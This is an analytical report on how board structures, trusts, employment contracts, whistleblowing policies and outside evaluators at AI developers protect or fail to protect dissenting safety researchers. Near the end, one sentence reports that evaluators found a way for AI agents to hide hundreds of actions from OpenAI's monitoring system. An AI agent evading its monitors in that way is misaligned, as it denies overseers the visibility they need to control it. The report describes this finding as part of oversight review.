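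The table includes only publicised cases. Before May 2024, OpenAI's agreements kept hundreds of former employees from criticising the company or explaining why they were silent. Other disputes end in a confidential settlement or a resignation that everyone calls friendly. Some of these people may have done worse than the experts in the table because no newspaper took up their cause. Others may have done better, for example if a manager withdrew a dismissal before anyone outside heard of it. The table therefore cannot show how much publicity improves an expert's chances, because it has no similar private disputes for comparison.

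### The costs of going public

An expert who goes to the press usually gives up whatever they could still negotiate. Barry Lynn lost the chance of an agreed departure from New America on the day his story appeared, and Jordan turned against Ross within days of Ross's press statement. A founder or donor who gives way after a public accusation appears to admit that it is true, so coverage can make a private compromise harder to reach.

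This effect is weaker when someone else can reverse the decision. The University of Toronto offered Azarova the directorship after the law faculty got a new dean, who was not defending his or her own decision. A company whose founder stays in charge for decades rarely has such a change of leadership.

Press coverage also brings scrutiny of the dissenter's record. Reporters ask the employer for its side, and colleagues with grievances have a reason to talk. Rumours about Ross's lectures appeared within days of his statement, and anonymous colleagues described Timnit Gebru as confrontational. Some of this is fair, since readers need to know whether an expert had other problems at work. But the employer holds the personnel file and can choose what to release, while the expert may have a duty of confidentiality to the employer.

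Press coverage of a dismissal can increase outside pressure on an employer, but it can also make the remaining experts more careful about what they say. Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal became public along with OpenAI's allegation that she had discriminated on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that a dismissal like hers sends a message to everyone still at the company. Employees who read about her case learned that objecting to a product might be followed by a damaging accusation in a national newspaper, whether or not it was true.

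## Boards and trusts at AI developers

Newspapers usually learn of a dismissal after it has happened. A board of directors can stop one in advance, because the chief executive answers to it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a trust or foundation also chooses most or all of the directors. To protect a dissenting expert from a founder or chief executive, a board would need four things:

1. Most of its members must be people the controller cannot remove. A director who can lose the seat for defending a researcher is in much the same position as the researcher.
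2. Staff must be able to reach the directors without going through the managers they are complaining about.
3. The board needs information of its own, for example from outside assessors, so that it can check what executives tell it.
4. It must hear of a proposed dismissal in time to delay or refuse it. A board that finds out afterwards can still order the expert's return, but only by publicly overruling its own chief executive.

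Power over directors is the easiest of these to check, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose it.

| Developer | Main holder of votes | Votes on general matters | Who can remove most directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 85.1% before its 2026 share offering | Musk |
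| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 50.1%, plus their ordinary shares | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | No founder majority | Not applicable | The OpenAI Foundation |

### Founders' votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Page and Brin hold most of their Alphabet votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so each needs the support of the other, or of enough outside shareholders, to replace a director. Zuckerberg can replace a Meta director without other shareholders' support, because he controls 60 percent of the votes while owning about 13 percent of the company, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). The difference comes from ten-vote shares. If 13 of every 100 shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, those 13 shares have 130 of the 217 votes.

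Alphabet and Meta elect their whole boards every year, so a founder with a majority of the votes can decline to re-elect a director. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, also lets a majority remove directors of such boards between elections without giving a reason.

Musk has still more control at SpaceX, xAI's owner, which sold shares to the public in 2026. He held 85.1 percent of the votes when the company published its prospectus that May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). CII (2026), an association of large American investors, objected in a letter to the company that holders of Class B shares would elect and remove 51 percent of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed. Musk owns most of that class. Under the terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, he also elects the remaining directors while he has a majority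 of all votes.

Musk could therefore fall below the usual 9.1 percent threshold for ten-vote shares and still choose most of the board, provided he kept a majority of the remaining Class B shares.

SpaceX's directors may not be able to dismiss Elon Musk as chief executive, because the company's rules give him an effective veto over his own removal, Deccan Chronicle reports. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who has studied shareholders who control companies despite owning small stakes, called the provision uncommon. He said boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25 percent of the votes at his car company, Tesla, enough to be influential but "not so much that I can't be overturned".

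*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that this freedom should worry even investors who trust Musk's judgment and may consider it an advantage. The freedom affects dismissed employees more immediately. The engineer Devin Kim says he wrote to Musk after xAI dismissed him. If Musk did not answer, Kim could turn only to directors who owed their seats to Musk.

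Directors at these companies may still object to a dismissal, and the founder may not care enough about one researcher to replace the directors, but they would be relying on the founder's tolerance. American law requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to have a way to receive confidential complaints from employees about accounting and auditing, but does not require the same for complaints about the safety of an AI model.

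### Shareholder votes at Alphabet

Some of Alphabet's outside shareholders tried to improve protection for dissenters through proposals on the company's whistleblower policies, which went to a vote at the 2020 and 2021 annual meetings. Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, sponsored the 2021 proposal, which sought an outside review of how well the policies worked. Trillium cited the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, AI ethics researchers who had been in disputes with Google. Alphabet's board opposed the review, and both proposals failed.

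The proposals could not have passed without the support of Page or Brin. If the founders hold a fraction *f* of the votes and oppose a proposal that wins a fraction *s* of the total, its support among the other votes is *s*/(1 − *f*). If *f* is 52 percent, a proposal that wins 10 percent of the total has the support of 21 percent of the other votes, and one that wins 24 percent has the support of half of them. Even with all the other votes, a proposal would win only 48 percent of the total and fail.

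Excluding the founders' votes matters most for a different proposal, which would give every Alphabet share one vote. In several years it has won roughly 30 percent of the total vote, which is more than 60 percent of the votes the founders don't control. The true share is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that every outside shareholder votes. A proposal on whistleblowers could have embarrassed the company with much less support than it needed to pass, and even if it had passed, it would only have been advice to the board.

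### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and tried to design a company that investors could not push into neglecting safety. They organised it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

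This duty does not specify who chooses the directors, so Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's designers, explains that a special class of shares, Class T, let the trustees elect gradually more directors as time passed and the company raised more money.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering, states that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust now generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board seats. Class T stock pays no dividends, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Under the 2023 design, they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot fill the trust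 with his own candidates.

The trust could help a dismissed researcher only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) reports that the trust also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. If a manager dismissed a researcher and Amodei refused to intervene, the researcher would have to persuade the directors to overrule him. If they also refused, the trustees could replace the Class T directors with people who might reverse the decision. Trustees are unlikely to use such a drastic power because of one employee, but directors who know it exists may take a complaint more seriously.

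A researcher would also have to explain a technical dispute to people from other fields. In October 2026, the trust had four members and one vacant seat. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, disagrees and calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". For a researcher with a grievance, the trustees' experience of running institutions may matter as much as their technical knowledge, because they would be judging whether managers had behaved properly.

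### What the offering changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company now has one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it. Four of the seven can therefore decide how its votes are cast. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares.

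The founders' real voting power is somewhat greater, because they also own Class A shares. The revised prospectus lists about 1.7 billion shares for the seven, including some options. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company, so the founders must own roughly 10 percent. If they all vote the same way, they have at least a tenth of the 49.9 percent of votes that belongs to Class A, which brings their total to about 55 percent.

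The founders could keep this control long after giving away most of their equity. Each has promised to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company. Each can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away as much as 98 percent of their equity. Class F disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three remained, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the votes.

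The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, where one man holds the power that Anthropic divides among seven founders. The difference is real, but the seven have worked together for years, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. A researcher who had fallen out with one founder could not count on the others for support.

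The founders' majority does not normally let them remove the trust's directors. Whether they can overrule the trust depends on who may change it, which the offering also seems to have altered. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call this a "kill switch" and see it as a sensible protection for investors against directors who pursue a mission badly. It works against a dissenter, because trustees who know that shareholders can abolish their power have a reason not to provoke them.

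Outside investors can no longer win even a simple majority of the general vote without Class F votes. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Anthropic employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry voting rights only on certain limited matters. The final say over the trust has moved from investors towards the people who run the company and work there. This could protect a popular researcher whose colleagues refused to support the founders, but it would do little for an unpopular one.

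Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once Class F is gone, so shareholders will not be able to replace all their elected directors at once. Class T has no expiry date, but Anthropic told investors that it had made rules for the possible disappearance of that class, to keep "long-term flexibility".

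At the time of the filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had appointed Narasimhan in April. Neither man works for Anthropic, so a researcher could at least take a complaint to someone outside management. But Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies controlled by one holder. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

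Anthropic comes closest to meeting the first condition, since a founder who wants to remove a critic cannot easily replace most of the board. No public dispute over a dismissed safety researcher has yet tested this arrangement. OpenAI's board had similar legal independence in 2023, but within five days of dismissing its chief executive it had to agree to reinstate him.

### OpenAI's board and Helen Toner's paper

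In November 2023, a non-profit board of six controlled OpenAI. Three of them worked for the company: Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. The directors chose their own successors. No investor had a vote, and Altman could not remove a director by himself.

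That October, Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. One way is to make a sacrifice that an insincere actor would avoid. The paper cited Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot, Claude, as an example. The same passage referred to the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged elsewhere.

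Altman complained to Toner. In an email to colleagues, which *The New York Times* described during the crisis, he wrote that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight and that the paper was dangerous to the company during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Altman's concern was reasonable, since a regulator could quote a director's criticism against the company. But Toner had a duty to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, which could require her to criticise the business.

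Accounts agree that Altman then wanted Toner, a critic, off the board, but they differ on what he did about it. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her removed. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, and McCauley denied having said so. Someone familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* that Altman had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. Altman later said that he should have handled the disagreement with "more grace and care".

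### Altman's removal and return

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. They gave few details to the public, the staff or Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of the decision shortly before the announcement.

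Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. When talks failed, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Losing them would have made the company worth far less. Many were loyal to Altman or baffled by the board's silence. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

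Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a software executive, and the economist Larry Summers. The departing directors got two concessions: an independent review and Altman's temporary exclusion from the board, which he rejoined in March 2024.

Toner said the board dismissed Altman because the directors could no longer believe what he told them. She said they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever supported part of this account in sworn testimony in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of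 lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. But he also said the board had rushed the process and lacked experience.

OpenAI's new board relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the company's summary, the firm attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for less than three days, also wrote that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

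These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors can lose trust in an executive partly over what he told them about safety without objecting to any particular product. Toner's paper and Altman's response to it probably added to the distrust, but Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the directors' evidence.

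OpenAI's board met the legal test of independence because it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did. But three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him lost their seats as a result. The board also relied for information on insiders who could change sides. Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, both signed the letter asking for his return.

A researcher would be in a weaker position than the directors were. Nearly all the staff were willing to quit in support of Altman, but colleagues will rarely do that for a critic, and the researcher may have no other way to put pressure on management. Directors who protect the researcher can win the vote and still have to give in if employees and investors side with the chief executive.

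### OpenAI's commitments of 2025

In October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the equity and Microsoft about 27 percent. More importantly for control, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

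OpenAI made several commitments to the two officials in return for their agreement not to oppose the plan:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require changes to an AI model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.
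- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receive its information on safety.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

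The committee had already become more independent. Altman was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but he left that September, and Kolter took over as chair. Kolter's right to information also corrects a weakness of the old board, whose directors in 2023 had depended largely on what Altman chose to tell them.

The Foundation is a less convincing check on the company. Nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganisation, and Altman belonged to both. If the company's board allowed an unfair dismissal, the Foundation's directors would mostly be reviewing their own decision. Two directors from outside the company's board can question such a decision, but they cannot outvote the rest.

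State officials are harder for OpenAI to influence, because Altman cannot appoint or dismiss them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, 13 months after accepting its commitments. But an interviewee told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement containing those commitments if the company's structure made it difficult to sell shares to the public at a good price.

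OpenAI's staff can contact directors, but doing so has not protected them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was later dismissed, says he received a warning for writing to the board, and Mikita Balesni lost his job within about two months of talking to a board member. Neither case proves that contacting a director caused the dismissal, but together they give employees little reason to feel safe doing the same.

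### A formal role in dismissals

No major AI developer is publicly known to give its board, a board committee or a trust a formal say before it dismisses a safety researcher. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a dangerous model, but managers can dismiss the person who would have warned the committee. Anthropic's trust can replace most of the board but has no right to be told of a dismissal. Under the 2023 design, the trustees receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, which would not normally include the loss of one employee.

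European banks show that a company can accept limits on its power to dismiss an expert. Under a 2013 European Union directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board members who supervise its executives. The head of risk must also be able to go to those members directly. Lawmakers adopted the directive after a financial crisis in which banks had taken risks they did not understand or control. The rule protects only one senior person, but it applies before the dismissal, so an executive cannot make the decision alone.

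An AI developer could adopt the same rule for the head of each team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Extending it to every safety researcher would be harder, because directors meet only a few times a year and know little about most employees' work, and a manager may need to quickly suspend someone who is leaking secrets. A smaller measure would let managers suspend a researcher on full pay while a committee of outside directors examined the evidence. If OpenAI had done this in October 2026, its directors could have asked what Tomek Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang had disclosed before deciding whether the three should lose their jobs.

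Such a right is only useful if the controller respects it. Fried and Reiter base their warning about AI companies on the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to guard its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. They argue that the arrangement hurt investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. In March 2025, the independent board alleged in court that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the company's activism, and had done so without consulting the board as the merger agreement required. Unilever replied that it had tried to follow the correct process. The right to be consulted gave the board grounds to sue but, by the board's own account, did not let it prevent the dismissal.

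Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. This would stop a founder from abolishing the committee, but at SpaceX, Musk could still choose its members. To protect a dissenter there, the law would also have to let someone other than Musk appoint the members, and require the committee's consent before a dismissal took effect.

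## Employment contracts and internal reporting channels

Where dismissals do not need board approval, a researcher who disagrees with management has to rely on other protections. The employment contract largely determines what the researcher could lose by speaking out. A reporting policy, if the company has one, lets the researcher raise a concern without going public. Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own statements.

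### What a researcher risks by speaking

A confidentiality clause forbids employees from disclosing information the company has not published, usually even after they leave. It does not normally cover opinions on public facts, but in AI research a date or a test result can reveal what a company is building. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, says the only confidential item the company could identify was a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–28. According to thezvi's summary of his account, such planning was already his team's public mission.

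Under publication approval rules, a researcher needs the company's consent before submitting a paper, even one that contains no secrets. Timnit Gebru needed this consent at Google. A manager can delay a paper for months without disciplining anyone, which leaves the researcher with no decision to appeal.

Unvested equity can be the largest sum at stake. Suppose a researcher is due $4 million in shares over four years, with none vesting until the end of the first year. If the company dismisses her in the eleventh month, she gets nothing, whereas a month later she would have kept $1 million. After two years, she still has $2 million unvested. If criticising the company at that point raises her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, her expected loss is $200,000, plus any lost salary.

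An employee automatically loses her unvested shares when she loses her job, so the company does not have to threaten to take them. Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million was due to vest. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration has no jury and offers little chance of appeal, and colleagues with the same complaint may never hear of the result. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it reveals nothing confidential. After press coverage forced OpenAI to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024, people asked about similar terms at Anthropic. In July that year, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had been removing non-disparagement clauses from its severance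 agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

The known terms at five developers are as follows:

| Developer | Criticism after leaving | Equity | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Standard exit papers no longer forbid it; clauses binding both sides remain | Promised in 2024 not to cancel vested units | The 2024 exit release required it; current terms not known |
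| Anthropic | Removed the ban from standard agreements; does not enforce old ones | Vesting began after six months for a researcher who left in 2026 | Not known |
| Google | Some published protection for safety reports | Not known | Stopped forcing employees into it after a 2018 walkout |
| Meta | No published protection | Not known | Not known |
| xAI | No published protection | A dismissed engineer alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting | Not known; its owner, SpaceX, has required it |

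The first column draws partly on the AI Safety Index, a rating of AI developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. AIWI reports the scores from the January 2026 edition. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating that neither confidentiality nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta and xAI received 0. A zero means that the company has not disclosed any such protection, which does not prove that its contracts silence anyone.

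These improvements are mostly voluntary. AIWI quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which pointed out that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had let it propose the agreements. Another developer could still write similar agreements.

### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo and the 12 other signatories published the letter on 4 June 2024. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles, which developers have adopted unevenly:

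1. *No ban on criticism about risks, and no interference with vested pay in response to it.* Anthropic has gone furthest on criticism. OpenAI has mostly complied but kept the clauses that bind both sides. Meta and xAI have made no known commitment.
2. *A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.* OpenAI has run an anonymous telephone line since April 2024, but no developer is known to offer a single process that reaches all three.
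3. *A culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.* Two Anthropic team leaders publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warnings in September 2026 and kept their jobs. OpenAI also let its researchers criticise it in public, but its dismissal of three of them that October has made others doubt that this is safe.
4. *No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.* No major developer is known to have agreed to this.

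Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signatories that the last principle was "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and that a leak from a leading developer could be dangerous. He also feared it would upset an informal bargain in which AI companies let employees talk openly about extinction as long as they kept confidential information secret.

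Achiam overstated what the letter asked for. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release secrets unnecessarily. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. Achiam is largely right if employees decide, and the promise is worth little if the company does. An outside body could decide instead, but it would need access to the secrets.

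### What the reporting policies contain

AIWI says a good reporting policy should specify details including who is protected, what they can report, who investigates, how long investigations take and how to appeal. It said that, by early 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full policy. OpenAI put the policy on its website in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy lets employees report anonymously through a telephone line, forbids retaliation and recognises their right to go to government agencies.

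AIWI's preliminary review found that the promise against retaliation might be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that it was unclear how separate the people handling reports were from the legal department, human resources and executives. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

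Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It named three channels through which employees could report AI safety concerns, with measures to keep their identities confidential. In a survey for the institute, it also described who was covered and how it protected people who reported outside the company. The Information later described OpenAI's newer policy as following similar steps by Anthropic, so Anthropic had apparently become more open by then.

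xAI told the institute that it had a policy but kept it private, according to the survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind and Meta had not published full policies by early 2026 either. Outsiders therefore cannot properly compare who investigates a report at these three companies or what happens to it afterwards.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores what the companies have disclosed, with 10 as the best mark:

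| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people protected | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy easy for them to find | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Information on reporting to outside authorities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Channels, access and coverage as a whole | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

For full marks on the people protected, a policy should cover current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and anyone who helps with a report. OpenAI's score of 3 predates its January policy revision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 7 or 8 for channels but averaged below 5 overall, so they must have done much worse on other parts of their policies. Google had the highest average, but AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that placed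 Google in the bottom three.

Ratings like these measure documents better than behaviour. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) listed no publicly reported case of retaliation at OpenAI since that summer. Within a year, the company had dismissed four people who had disagreed with it over safety or product policy, although it denies that the disagreements were the reason. It would be more informative to know how many reports a company receives and how many of the people who make them later leave. Slightly more than half of the companies in a 2024 Dutch study published some statistics of this kind, but AIWI found no major AI company that did.

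### One concern, step by step

Suppose that a researcher at OpenAI discovers that colleagues skipped a test for biological-weapons risk so that a new model could ship on time.

1. She has to find out how to report it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their employer's system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on it.
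2. She calls the anonymous line. If only five people knew about the test, the details of her report may identify her anyway.
3. The legal team receives the report. It has a duty to protect the company, and would have to defend it if she later sued.
4. Someone decides whether she has reported a breach or only a disagreement about how much testing is enough. This requires technical knowledge that lawyers may lack. If no law or company rule required the test, they can close the case.
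5. If the case continues, an investigator questions her colleagues. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not promise to keep attorney-client privilege from shielding its investigations, so she might be unable to obtain the findings even in a lawsuit.
6. An executive decides whether to delay the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release, but only if somebody tells it in time. Without a deadline for an answer, the model may ship before she gets one.
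7. Her manager gives her a poor review some months later. She suspects retaliation, but has to show a connection to a report that was supposed to be anonymous.

A safety concern is probably most likely to stall at the fourth step, because reporting systems are designed mainly for wrongdoing and a researcher may be worried about a decision that broke no rule. The seventh step may explain why some people never start the process. An insider told AIWI that they expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

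She can also go to a government agency, but this helps only if the agency has authority over the test. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for employees the separate legal protections in California and the European Union.

### Outside evaluators as a new channel

In 2026, outside organisations that test a developer's models and safety practices began to offer employees another way to report problems. Some of these evaluators now work inside the developer's offices. Employees who keep to the agreed terms can tell an authorised evaluator about a problem without leaking, and the evaluator may be able to publish information that employees are not allowed to.

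On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the non-profit METR was receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design (architecture).

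Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what they cover. Evaluators with less access get weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how such access can inform the public. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated from one of its main indicators that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

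OpenAI allowed less in an earlier pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but that OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their computers on the premises. They found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact.

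In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. They vary widely:

| Evaluator and developer | Size or length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Staff may share most information | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | Summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions themselves |
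| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Approved staff; assessors must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Approved researchers | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's terms also say that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, thezvi reports.

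*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, from UA.News, reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, except on the excluded subjects. Employees can therefore tell roughly what they may share, but it is less clear whether their conversations can stay private. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but the reported terms do not guarantee them.

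OpenAI's known rules on contact are addressed to the assessors, and no equivalent written rules for its staff are public. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, told *The Wall Street Journal*, in a report republished by Hindustan Times, that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties".

### Trade secrets, security and the critics' reply

Developers defend the limits mainly as protection for trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used the same argument when lobbying against laws that contain whistleblower protections, according to The Information. A few sentences can explain a valuable design, and a company cannot undo the disclosure. Evaluators' employees may later join a rival. METR also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a careless remark could reveal one company's secret to the other.

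Security is a further reason for caution, because every outside organisation with access gives hackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models in March, and that others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. That February, METR (2026) had described its precautions, which include background checks, six levels of confidentiality and mock questioning to train staff not to reveal secrets. Within METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output.

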